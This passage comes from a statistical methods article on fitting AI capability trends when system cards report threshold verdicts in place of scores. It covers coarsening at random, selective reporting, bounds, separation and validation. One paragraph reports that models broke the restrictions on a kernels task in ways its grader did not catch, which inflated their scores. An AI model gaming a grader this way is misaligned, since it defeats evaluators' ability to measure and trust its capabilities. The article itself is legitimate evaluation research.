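| "no more capable than model B" | order constraint, with no separate verdict |
| rule-out test passed | no domain verdict |
| first verdict under a revised definition | new cut-point, unless the developer links it to the old one |

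An analyst who wants to predict the developer's decisions rather than the model's capability can give "cannot rule out" its own category. The trend then also reflects changes in the developer's caution and in the quality of its tests.

Few of the verdicts above could be used under this rule. Anthropic's CB-1 verdicts are precautionary, and its full assessments for CB-2 all reached the same answer, so neither series is enough to estimate a slope. OpenAI's verdict on the Critical level for cybersecurity changed once, between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. An analyst can record the crossing as an interval-censored date, meaning one known only to fall between two other dates. That single interval gives a rough date for the crossing but no rate of progress.

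## What if the developer chose to give a verdict instead of a number?

Interval regression models the probability that a score falls in the range a verdict gives, such as "below 50%", but not the developer's decision to give a verdict instead of a number. Leaving this out doesn't bias the estimates if the decision carries no information about the score beyond the verdict itself. But if a developer published exact numbers for low scores and only verdicts for scores just below the threshold, the estimates would be biased even if every verdict were true.

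Statisticians call data coarse when each observation gives only a set of values that contains the true one. Rounded, censored and missing values are examples. Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, established when an analyst can ignore the process that made the data coarse. The main condition is coarsening at random.

### Coarsening at random

Jaeger (2011), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, states the condition for a finite list of possible scores, which covers any test that counts solved tasks. Let R be the range that the developer publishes. For every range U that the developer might publish,

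P(R = U | y* = y) must be the same for every possible score y in U.

The developer must be equally likely to write "below 50%" whichever score under 50% the model got.

The ordinary likelihood is then valid because the developer's choice drops out of it. Let f be the normal density around the trend value, and let q(y) be the probability that the developer writes "below 50%" when the score is y. The full probability of reading this verdict is

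∫ f(y) q(y) dy, over scores below 50%.

If q(y) has the same value q throughout the range, it moves outside the integral:

q × ∫ f(y) dy = q × Φ((c − μ)/σ).

The logarithm of this is ln q plus the usual term for a left-censored score. Since ln q is the same for every line the analyst tries, it doesn't affect which line fits best. This step needs Heitjan and Rubin's other condition, that the parameters of the reporting process are distinct from those of the scores, which here means that q mustn't depend on α, β or σ.

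The condition allows the choice to depend on the score, as long as q is the same for every score inside the range. Suppose a developer always writes "below 50%" for scores under 50% and prints every other score. Then q is 1 throughout the range, so the condition holds. It also holds for a developer who always reports one of Anthropic's three virology zones.

The choice may also depend on other published facts, such as the release date. In one of Jaeger's examples, doctors run a second medical test only if the first is positive. The second result is often missing, but whether it is missing depends only on the first result. Similarly, a developer might run a hard cyber test only on models that passed an easier one. If the developer publishes the easier score, the analyst can model the two tests jointly. Fitting the hard test alone could still give a biased trend, because the models that took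 it were probably stronger than average for their dates.

Jaeger uses the Monty Hall puzzle to show how the condition can fail. A contestant picks door A, and the host, who knows where the prize is, must open one of the other doors without revealing the prize. He opens door B. If the prize is behind C, he had no choice, but if it is behind A, he would have opened B only half the time. So the prize is twice as likely to be behind C as behind A. A contestant who considers only that the prize isn't behind B will wrongly give A and C equal chances. A reader who considers only that the score was "below 50%" makes the same mistake if the developer's choice of those words depended on how far below 50% the score was.

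Jaeger argues that it is usually more reasonable to assume a stronger condition, which is that the choice of how to divide up the possible values does not depend on the true value. For a system card, the best evidence of this would be a reporting template that the developer wrote before running the test.

### A near miss reported as "below 50%"

Suppose a developer prints the score if it is under 40% or at least 50%, and otherwise writes only "below 50%". The probability of that verdict is 0 for a score of 30% and 1 for a score of 45%, so the condition fails, and the verdict means that the score is at least 40% but below 50%.

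A result in Jaeger's paper shows that no other choice of probabilities would make this reporting scheme satisfy coarsening at random. When the score is 45%, the developer always says "below 50%", so that statement has probability 1. The condition would require it to have probability 1 when the score is 30% too, but the developer sometimes prints 30% instead. An analyst who knows which statements are possible can therefore reject coarsening at random without knowing how often the developer makes each one. However, a scheme that passes this check may still violate the condition.

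The four-model series that illustrated the EM algorithm, with a "below 50%" verdict followed by three exact scores, shows how large the error can be. With σ still at 0.5 logits, the two codings of the verdict give:

| Coding of "below 50%" | Implied score | Trend value at t = 0 | Slope in logits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 50% | 37% | 42% | 0.62 |
| 40% to 50% | 45% | 48% | 0.52 |

The wide interval lowers the start of the trend by six percentage points, so progress looks about 20% faster than under the correct coding. If the verdict had come at the end of the series, the same error would have made progress look slower.

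An analyst who knows the rule can correct for it by raising the lower limit to 40%. The printed scores need no correction, because the decision to print them depends only on scores that readers can see.

If the analyst doesn't know the rule, more data won't remove the bias. Suppose many models share a release date, the true trend value is 50% and σ is 0.5. About 29% of the models will score between 40% and 50%. With the wide coding, the estimated trend value will approach 48.3% as the number of models grows.

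An analyst may be able to detect such a rule from scores that the developer publishes later. If the trend value is 37%, about 30% of the scores below 50% should lie between 40% and 50%. If the scores behind five "below 50%" verdicts all fell in that band, the analyst would have good reason to suspect selective reporting, since this would happen by chance only about once in 400 times.

### Documented reporting practices

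Developers openly describe some of their reporting choices. The table classifies several from November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

| Practice | Kind | What the analyst has |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reports the highest score across snapshots | selection of a maximum | an exact score for the best version |
| Anthropic drops two variants of the kernels task | missing data | no new score on those variants |
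| Anthropic reports only the easy variants of the quadruped task | missing data | no score on the harder variants |
| Google retires its other cyber tests | missing data | no new score on those tests |
| Google counts a multi-stage attack only if the model completes it | coarsening of the number of stages | an exact count of completed attacks |

Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.5 with safety training and several without, as well as the final release candidate. Different snapshots did best in different domains, and the company combined the highest scores as a conservative estimate of what the model could do. The best biology and cyber scores may therefore come from different versions.

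The maximum score tends to rise with the number of snapshots. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, the best of three snapshots will be on average 0.17 logits above the mean, and the best of ten will be 0.31 above. A developer who moved from three snapshots to ten would appear to gain 0.14 logits without any improvement in the models.

The released model's score on the first virology task does lie in the interval [0%, 84.5%], but the interval doesn't meet the condition for coarsening at random. Snapshots of one model resemble each other, so a best score of 84.5% is much more likely if the released model scored 80% than if it scored 20%. The regression wouldn't account for this and would use the report only as evidence that the score was no higher than 84.5%. If the analyst coded every model in a series this way, the likelihood would keep rising as the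 trend line fell, so no line would fit best. It is safer to fit the trend to the maxima and describe it as a trend in best-snapshot scores.

Anthropic gave two reasons for dropping the "multicore" and "vec" variants of the kernels task. Recent models had saturated them, and its scaffold repeatedly prompted the model about whether it could do more, which often led the model to break the variants' restrictions in ways the grader didn't catch. This made the scores too high, because they partly measured the model's willingness to break the rules.

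These missing scores don't affect a trend on the remaining variant. For a trend on a dropped variant, it matters which scores led Anthropic to drop it. An analyst can treat the gap as ignorable if Anthropic relied on earlier models' published scores, but not if it relied on unpublished scores for Opus 4.5, because the gap would then depend on the missing values themselves. The company's phrase "recent Claude models" could mean either. In both cases, entering a right-censored score near the ceiling would be unwise, because the high scores may not have been valid.

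In the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, Google says its retired cyber tests "add little signal" beyond the benchmark it kept. This might be because models had reached the ceiling on the retired tests, or because their scores rose and fell with those on the benchmark. Only the first explanation would suggest a lower limit for scores on the retired tests, so an analyst should treat those scores as missing.

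Google's newer cyber challenges simulate whole attacks, with stages such as reconnaissance and exploiting a vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 attacks, but it may have completed some of the stages. Zero is an exact count for a trend in completed attacks, but it is coarse data for a trend in completed stages, since it shows only that the model missed at least one stage of every attack. This coarsening would be at random if Google had chosen the all-or-nothing count before seeing the results.

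### What the audits found

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one card, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any card. For most of the tests, two analysts scored the card separately, and then all three authors settled disagreements. The companies could comment on the results.

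None of the cards gave an example question, a full account of how the model was prompted and equipped, or specific results that would have changed the developer's conclusions. The last omission matters most for coarsening. If a developer announces in advance which results would change its conclusions and how it will report them, readers have more reason to assume that the wording didn't depend on the score.

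Even an exact score can mislead if the card doesn't describe the version of the test. OpenAI reported 59% for both o1 and o3 on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's developer, SecureBio, later ran a harder version that requires all the correct answers, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The first pair of scores shows no progress from o1 to o3, and Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated.

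The audit measured how much the developers left out, but not whether they left out more when scores were high, so an analyst can't use it to check whether coarsening at random holds. Reed and colleagues mention security, commercial value and the risk of test questions leaking into training data as possible reasons for some omissions. They also chose a small sample of cards that were among the most detailed at the time. Their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over the years.

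A later and much larger audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers public AI evaluations in general, not just tests of dangerous capabilities. In about 102,000 results from 5,816 models, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark reported by both the developer and an outside party, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of those basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

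Independent scores could show whether a developer's verdicts tend to hide near misses, but such scores are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. An analyst therefore can't simply substitute an outsider's score for the developer's unreported one.

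### Modelling the choice

An analyst who doubts that coarsening is at random can add an equation for the developer's choice and estimate it together with the trend. The economist James Heckman developed this approach in the 1970s to study wages, which researchers observe only for people who have jobs.

In a version for system cards, the developer gives a verdict when g + u is above zero. Here g represents the known influences on reporting, such as the developer's template, and u is a standard normal error. The correlation between u and the model's distance from the trend is ρ. If ρ is positive, the developer is more likely to give a verdict when a model scores unusually well for its date. The probability of a verdict at score y is then

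q(y) = Φ([g + ρ(y − μ)/σ] / √(1 − ρ²)).

A verdict of "below 50%" contributes the integral of f(y)q(y) over scores below 50% to the likelihood, and an exact score y contributes f(y)[1 − q(y)]. If ρ is zero, q does not depend on y, and the trend estimates are the same as in ordinary interval regression.

Suppose the trend value is 37%, σ is 0.5 and g is zero, so the developer gives verdicts on half of its models. A verdict of "below 50%" then implies a score of 34% if ρ is zero and 40% if ρ is 0.8.

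However, ρ is very hard to estimate because the analyst never sees the scores behind the verdicts. A good estimate needs a variable that affects how a developer reports but is unrelated to how its models score. A new disclosure law might qualify, if it didn't coincide with a change in the tests or the models. Without such a variable, the estimate of ρ depends heavily on the assumption that both errors are normally distributed. The extra parameters are also hard to estimate from a series of only five or ten models.

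### Bounds

In *Inference on Regressions with Interval Data on a Regressor or Outcome*, Charles Manski and Elie Tamer (2002) avoid assuming where a value lies within its interval. Their method gives a range of possible regression lines instead of one best line.

For a short series, a simple approach is to find the lowest and highest least-squares slopes that the verdicts allow. Because the slope is a weighted sum of the scores, these extremes occur at the limits of the intervals. The slope is lowest when early scores are at their upper limits and late scores are at their lower limits, and highest when the reverse is true.

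In the four-model series, if the first score is m in logits, the slope is 0.46 − 0.3m. The bounds are:

| What the analyst assumes about the first score | Lowest slope | Highest slope |
|---|---|---|
| below 50% | 0.46 | no limit |
| 1% to 50% | 0.46 | 1.84 |
| 40% to 50% | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Selective reporting can't invalidate these bounds, because "below 50%" is true whatever the developer's reason for writing it. But on the logit scale, one-sided verdicts often leave the slope unbounded in one direction, and fixing this with a floor of 1% adds an assumption. On the percentage scale, the bounds are finite without that assumption, and progress in this series is between 9.2 and 24.2 percentage points a year. This range is still too wide for most forecasts, and it doesn't include the uncertainty from ordinary scatter.

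### Shifting the scores towards the threshold

A sensitivity analysis shows how much selective reporting it would take to change a conclusion. In each round of the EM algorithm, the analyst calculates the implied score m as usual, then moves it a fraction k of the way towards the threshold c:

m + k(c − m).

When k is 0, this is ordinary interval regression. When k is 1, the score sits at the threshold, as in threshold imputation. The four-model series gives:

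| k | Score used for "below 50%" | Trend value at t = 0 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 42.1% | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 41% | 45.3% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 47.7% | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 47% | 49.7% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 50% | 51.5% | 0.46 |

The slope stays positive throughout, so selective reporting of the first score can't account for all of the upward trend in this fit, but it could account for about a quarter of the estimated rate of progress. The correct coding in the earlier example, 40% to 50%, gave a slope of 0.52, close to the result for k = 0.5.

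The data can't determine k, so the analyst should choose a plausible range before seeing the results. To judge what is plausible, the analyst can translate k into a reporting habit. Suppose the developer is ten times as likely to give a verdict for a score of 50% as for one of 10%, and this probability changes by a constant factor per logit across all scores. At the k = 0 fit, this would move the implied score from 37% to 40%, which corresponds to a k of about 0.22. A k near 1 would require the developer to use verdicts almost only for scores just under the threshold.

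This method covers only one direction of selective reporting. A developer might report exact scores when they are just above 80% but say only "above 80%" when they are much higher, perhaps because of security concerns. The unreported scores would then be further from the threshold than the regression assumes. For "above" verdicts, the analyst should also try shifting the scores upwards, for example to 95%. The logit scale has no natural stopping point in that direction.

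## How much can a short series with many verdicts establish?

An analyst may be unable to estimate a trend even when the reports are honest and correctly coded. Some quantities are not identified, meaning that no number of reports of the same kind could determine them. Others could be estimated from a long series but have no finite estimate in a series of five or ten models.

### Verdicts on a single threshold

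If every report is either "below 50%" or "above 50%", interval regression reduces to a probit. Like the ordered probit for domain verdicts, it can estimate when the trend crosses the threshold but not the slope in logits. The probability of "above c" is Φ((α + βt − c)/σ), which depends on the slope only through β/σ. Two very different series can therefore produce verdicts with the same probabilities:

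| | Slow series | Fast series |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, in logits a year | 0.5 | 2 |
| σ, in logits | 0.25 | 1 |
| Trend reaches 50% at | t = 2 | t = 2 |
| Chance of "above 50%" at t = 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Chance of "above 50%" at t = 3 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Trend value at t = 3 | 62% | 88% |

The analyst can estimate β/σ, which is 2 per year in both series, but can't forecast any other score. The slow series reaches 80% at t = 4.8 and the fast one at t = 2.7.

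Zens and Steel fix σ at 1 in a probit model, as is usual. An analyst who does this should report the slope in units of scatter, not in logits per year.

### A clean split

Even the ratio β/σ has no finite estimate after a clean split, as in the earlier example of three domain verdicts below a level followed by three above it. Statisticians call this pattern separation. Suppose the six releases are a year apart, at t = 0 to t = 5. With the crossing at t = 2.5, the probability of all six verdicts is:

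| β/σ, per year | Probability of the six verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 8 | 99.99% |

The verdicts put no upper limit on the slope, but they contain some evidence of progress. If three "below" and three "above" verdicts came in random order, all the "below" verdicts would come first only one time in 20, or one time in 252 with five of each. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) concludes that this pattern, called complete separation, makes meaningful estimation impossible in yes-or-no models. But *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) shows that inference is still possible when the maximum likelihood estimate doesn't exist. One approach is to keep every slope that would produce the six verdicts at least 5% of the time. This gives a lower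 limit of about 0.19σ a year and no upper limit.

Software doesn't always warn about separation. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) fitted a model of team strength to basketball results from a period when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. R estimated the gap between the 76ers and the San Antonio Spurs at −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning. The true estimate was minus infinity. A standard test on that output would find no evidence of a difference, although the Spurs had won 13 of 17.

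Separation is common in small datasets. In simulations for a clinical trial method, *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) found complete separation in 18% of datasets with 49 observations, 3.4% with 98 and none with 490. A series of system cards is much shorter than these datasets. If capabilities are rising quickly compared with the scatter, complete separation is the most likely outcome.

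Kosmidis and Firth prove that adding a penalty based on the Jeffreys prior always gives a finite estimate, including in a probit model. The penalty pulls the fitted probabilities towards 50%. For the six verdicts above, it gives a slope of about 0.73σ a year, with a conventional 95% interval of −0.2σ to 1.7σ. This interval excludes a slope of 3σ a year, even though the six verdicts would appear 87% of the time under that slope and 29% of the time under the penalised estimate. Kosmidis and Firth warn that intervals around the estimator must miss a sufficiently large true slope, because the estimator can take only finitely many values. The penalty is useful for keeping software stable, but the analyst shouldn't present its result as a measured rate of progress.

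### How a second threshold helps

A second known threshold can supply the missing scale, because we know how many logits separate the two. Suppose that, among many models released at about the same time, 34.5% score below 50% and 0.9% score above 80%. On the normal curve, the 50% threshold is then 0.4 standard deviations below the trend value, and the 80% threshold is 2.37 above it. The thresholds are 1.386 logits apart, so σ is 1.386/2.77, or 0.5 logits, and the trend value is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2 logits.

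This only works if the threshold values are right. Carson and Sun point out that a Tobit estimate is inconsistent (it doesn't approach the true value as the sample grows) if the analyst codes the threshold wrongly. In the example, coding the upper threshold as 90% instead of 80% would increase the estimate of σ by 59%, and would increase the slope by the same percentage in a series made up only of verdicts on these two thresholds.

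With few models, two thresholds may still not be enough. Suppose the six yearly models fall into Anthropic's three virology zones in order: two below 50%, two between 50% and 80%, and two above 80%. A straight line can pass through all six ranges, so the best estimate of the scatter, σ, is zero. If the true scatter is also zero, the trend crosses 50% between t = 1 and t = 2, and 80% between t = 3 and t = 4. It therefore gains 1.386 logits in one to three years, a slope of 0.46 to 1.39 logits a year. Two thresholds constrain the slope much more than one would, but any scatter widens the range.

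Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026), in *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give a general rule for models of this kind. A finite estimate exists only if the data overlap, meaning that an analyst can't keep moving the parameters in one direction without eventually making some report less probable. They check this with a linear program, a standard calculation that takes little computing time. For a series made up only of verdicts with known thresholds, an analyst can do part of the check by plotting the reported ranges. If a single straight line can pass through all of them, the data don't overlap and the analyst needs outside information about σ.

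### Exact scores that lie on a line

A few exact scores supply a scale but can cause a different failure. In the five-release series, the two exact scores were −1 and 1 in centred logits, and a line with a slope of 1 passes through both. It also agrees with all three verdicts. The density of an exact score on the line is 0.399/σ, which grows without limit as σ shrinks:

| σ | Log-likelihood of the line with slope 1 |
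|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.64 |
| 0.1 | 2.77 |
| 0.01 | 7.37 |
| 0.001 | 11.98 |

Software that estimates σ here will either fail or stop at a tiny value and report a slope with almost no uncertainty. The example avoided this by fixing σ at 0.5.

A third exact score that lies off the line prevents the collapse, but maximum likelihood still tends to underestimate σ. With n exact scores and no verdicts, the average estimate of σ² is (n − 2)/n times the true value, or half of it when n is 4. The usual multiplier of 1.96 for a 95% interval is also too small. Ordinary regression uses 4.30 with four scores and 2.31 with ten. A series with many verdicts has no equally simple correction, so the analyst should test the interval by simulation.

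### Three sources of information about σ

A Bayesian analyst can put a prior on σ, perhaps based on the scatter on similar tests with published scores. A log-normal prior with a median of 0.5 logits and a 95% range of 0.25 to 1 would be reasonable for the five-release series if similar tests showed that much scatter. Because this prior falls to zero very quickly as σ approaches zero, it also prevents the collapse. But if the analyst has no prior view of the line, two exact scores contain no information about σ, since some line always passes through both. The width of the final interval then comes mostly from the prior. With the exact scores alone, the standard error of the slope would be 0.18 if σ were 0.25 and 0.71 if σ were 1, so the analyst should show results for more than one prior.

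Zens and Steel prove that, under their priors, a Tobit model with a one-sided limit has a valid posterior only if the data include at least two uncensored observations. Their prior for the slope becomes narrower as σ shrinks, which penalises a steep line with no scatter. With a flat prior for the slope, two exact scores would not be enough. They also note that σ becomes harder to estimate as the share of censored observations rises.

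Most results in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* come from ten attempts by each model at each task. The variation between attempts gives a standard error s for each score, and using √(σ² + s²) in the likelihood keeps the total scatter above zero.

Repeated runs measure only the noise within one model's result, so they cannot show how far models of the same date differ from each other. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, the mean of ten has a standard error of 0.063. An analyst who used 0.063 as the total scatter when the true value was 0.5 would report intervals about eight times too narrow.

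**Pooling.** A hierarchical model fits several tests together and assumes that their slopes, or their values of σ, come from a common distribution. Suppose one test alone gives a slope of 1.0 logit a year with a standard error of 0.354. Slopes on comparable tests average 0.6 and have a standard deviation of 0.2. The combined estimate weights each number by one over its variance:

(1.0/0.125 + 0.6/0.04) / (1/0.125 + 1/0.04) = 0.70.

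The standard error falls to 0.17, but three quarters of the weight comes from the other tests. Pooling is sensible if the tests are comparable. If a developer had removed virology papers from its training data, progress on a virology test might be slower than on the rest, and pooling would hide the difference.

### Epoch's joint model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show how pooling can work across many tests. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They give each AI model one capability score C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted benchmark score p satisfies

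ln(p/(1−p)) = a(C − D).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The dataset has 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs have no score. The joint fit can still be used to compare two models with no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

The joint model has its own identification problem. Adding the same number to every capability C and difficulty D leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope a. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, but the analyst still has to choose a benchmark before converting a one-unit gain into percentage points.

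Their fitting method can't handle one-sided reports such as "below 50%", because it uses least squares with a penalty on large parameter values and needs a number for every result. To include such a verdict, an analyst would have to assume a distribution for the scatter and replace the squared error for that result with the logarithm of the verdict's probability. The model's other scores would then help estimate its capability, and the verdict would mainly help estimate the test's difficulty.

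This would require the tests to have enough models in common. Ho and colleagues exclude models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Many dangerous-capability tests are private and have been run only on the developer's own models, so their links to other tests would be weak.

A score near 0% has a milder form of the same problem as a verdict, because it shows that a benchmark is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. They also acknowledge that a single capability number misses specialisation. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted at identifying locations from images.

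### If the scatter isn't normal or constant

When every score is exact, ordinary least squares gives an unbiased slope as long as the scatter averages zero at each date. The scatter can have any shape and can grow or shrink over time. A Tobit model needs stronger assumptions because it uses σ and the normal curve to estimate the typical score behind a verdict. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *A multiplier bootstrap score test for Tobit specification*, note that wrong assumptions make the estimates inconsistent.

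For example, suppose a developer releases a large number of models on two dates one year apart. The true trend value rises from 0 to 1 logit, or from 50% to 73%, while σ falls from 1 to 0.25. The developer prints every score above 50% and otherwise writes "below 50%". A Tobit model with a single σ estimates σ at 0.57, which is too small for the early models. It therefore places their hidden scores too close to 50% and estimates the early trend value at 0.21 logits instead of 0. The estimated slope is 0.79 instead of 1, and adding more models does not correct it.

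The shape of the scatter may matter less than a change in its size. Suppose σ stays at 1 logit, but the scatter follows a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than a normal one. If the later models score so high that the developer prints every score, the early trend value is off by only about 0.06 logits. A strongly lopsided distribution could cause a larger error.

One solution is to let σ change with the release date. *Heteroscedastic Tobit Regression* describes a version in which the logarithm of σ has its own linear trend. In a long series this would correct the problem in the example above, but it adds another parameter to a model that may already have too many for ten reports.

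The economist James Powell proposed a different solution in the 1980s, which uses the median instead of the mean. If more than half of the scores at a given date are above 50%, replacing all the lower ones with 50% doesn't change the median. Powell's method, censored least absolute deviations, enters c for every "below c" and chooses the line that minimises

Σ |yᵢ − max(c, α + βtᵢ)|.

Unlike threshold imputation, the method also replaces the line's prediction with c whenever the line falls below c. It assumes only that the scatter has a median of zero at each date, so the scatter doesn't have to be normal or have a constant σ.

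Powell's method can be erratic in a short series. For the four-model series ("below 50%", then 0.9, 0.4 and 1.7 logits), it gives a slope of 1.3, compared with 0.62 from interval regression. Its best line passes through the last two scores and treats the first exact score as an outlier, with a total error of 0.90. A line with a slope of 0.57 is another local minimum, with a total error of 1.07, so a search could easily stop there. Small changes in the scores could switch the answer from one line to the other.

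The theory behind these estimators also concerns long series. *Estimation of a Dynamic Tobit Model with a Unit Root* (2025) derives the behaviour of maximum likelihood and Powell's estimator as the number of time periods grows. *Interval-censored linear quantile regression* (2024) extends median regression to two-sided intervals, but its method first estimates how values are distributed within the intervals, and a handful of system cards provides too little data for that.

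### Testing the assumptions

Li and colleagues developed a test for whether a Tobit model's straight line is correct. Each residual is the distance from the line to the exact score or, for a verdict, to the implied score. If the model is right, these residuals should average zero at every fitted value. The test adds them up in order of fitted value and checks whether the running total strays too far from zero, using simulated reweighting of the data to set the limit.

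In a capability trend, this order matches the order of release, or its reverse if scores are falling. The test could therefore detect a trend that bends, but it could easily miss a difference between developers that is unrelated to the release date. Li and colleagues stress that passing the test doesn't prove the model is correct.

With ten models, a pass is weak evidence. Suppose σ doubles between the first five models and the last five, and the analyst has ten exact scores and already knows the slope. A standard F test for an increase in variance, at the 5% level, would detect the change only about a third of the time, and less often if verdicts replaced some of the scores.

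Acceleration in progress is also hard to establish. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, their method still detected acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They recommend treating such a result as a reason to investigate further.

### Hiding scores that are already known

An analyst can test these methods on AI data by hiding published scores and trying to recover the trend. An example in Stata's documentation shows the basic step with the fuel economy of 74 cars. It treats known values of 17 miles per gallon or less as unobservable and fits a Tobit model to the 56 exact values and 18 censored ones.

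A small trial is possible with the capability estimates that Ho and colleagues publish for six Claude models:

| Model | Release | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | July 2023 | 1.40 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.26 |

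A least-squares line through all six values rises by 0.49 units a year. Suppose the last two had been published only as "above 2.0", or only as "above 2.2". Both thresholds are invented, and the resulting intervals have no midpoints to test because the scale has no upper limit.

| Method | Slope with "above 2.0" | Slope with "above 2.2" |
|---|---|---|
| Interval regression | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Verdicts left out | 0.46 | 0.46 |
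| Threshold imputation | 0.35 | 0.47 |

With the lower threshold, interval regression does no better than leaving the verdicts out, because the first four models already make both verdicts almost certain. Threshold imputation reduces the estimated slope by 30%. It also predicts 2.08 for Claude Opus 4, while interval regression predicts 2.23 and the published value is 2.26. With the higher threshold, the hidden values are so close to the limit that threshold imputation does little harm.

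The trial also shows that underestimating σ can make the interval too narrow. With "above 2.0", the usual 95% interval from interval regression is 0.43 to 0.486, which just excludes the full-data slope of 0.495. Because the verdicts add almost no information, the analyst can use the small-sample correction for four exact scores, which widens the interval to 0.36 to 0.55.

This is only one series, and its values are estimates from a joint model, which may be smoother than scores on a single test. A proper validation would have five steps:

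1. Choose many series with exact scores and consistent test procedures, and fit a line to each full series.
2. Hide some scores behind thresholds that someone has actually used, such as Anthropic's 50% and 80%. Try several reporting rules, including one that hides only near misses.
3. Refit each series with interval regression, midpoints, thresholds and the verdicts left out.
4. Compare the slopes with those from the full data, and count how often each method's 95% interval contains the full-data slope.
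5. Remove the latest models entirely, forecast their scores and compare the errors.

The UK AI Security Institute has suitable data for step 2, since it compares models with expert baselines of 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models first passed the biology baseline in early 2024. If the institute had published only "below" or "above" for the best model at each date, every "below" would have come before every "above", so readers could not have estimated the rate of progress.

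For step 5, the analyst should try several cut-off dates. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose a difficult one, September 2024, and found that a forecast made then would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived just afterwards.

Step 4 needs many series. With 38 independent benchmarks, the standard error of a 95% coverage rate would be about 3.5 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a method whose true coverage was 80%, but not one whose true coverage was 90%. Real benchmarks share many of the same models, so the estimate would be less precise.

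### A checklist for reporting a censored trend

An analyst who publishes a trend based partly on verdicts should include:

- **The data:** the number of exact scores, one-sided verdicts, bands and missing scores, with the original wording and coded limits of each report.
- **The measurement:** the test version, the statistic, the number of runs and the scale used for fitting.
- **Existence of the estimate:** whether the verdicts split cleanly, and whether one straight line passes through every range. A huge coefficient with an even larger standard error is a warning sign.
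- **The scatter:** whether σ was estimated, fixed or given a prior, and the slope and interval at half and twice the chosen value.
- **The result:** the slope with a likelihood-ratio or Bayesian interval, and the crossing date as a separate result. If the data only bracket the crossing, the analyst should give the two dates and no slope.
- **The influence of the verdicts:** the slope from the exact scores alone, and the slope after removing each verdict in turn.
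- **Selective reporting:** how far the slope moves if the hidden scores lie closer to the threshold, or further from it, than the model assumes.
- **Validation:** the results of hiding known scores from the same test or a similar one.
- **The files:** the coded data and the program, so that others can change a disputed interval and refit the trend.
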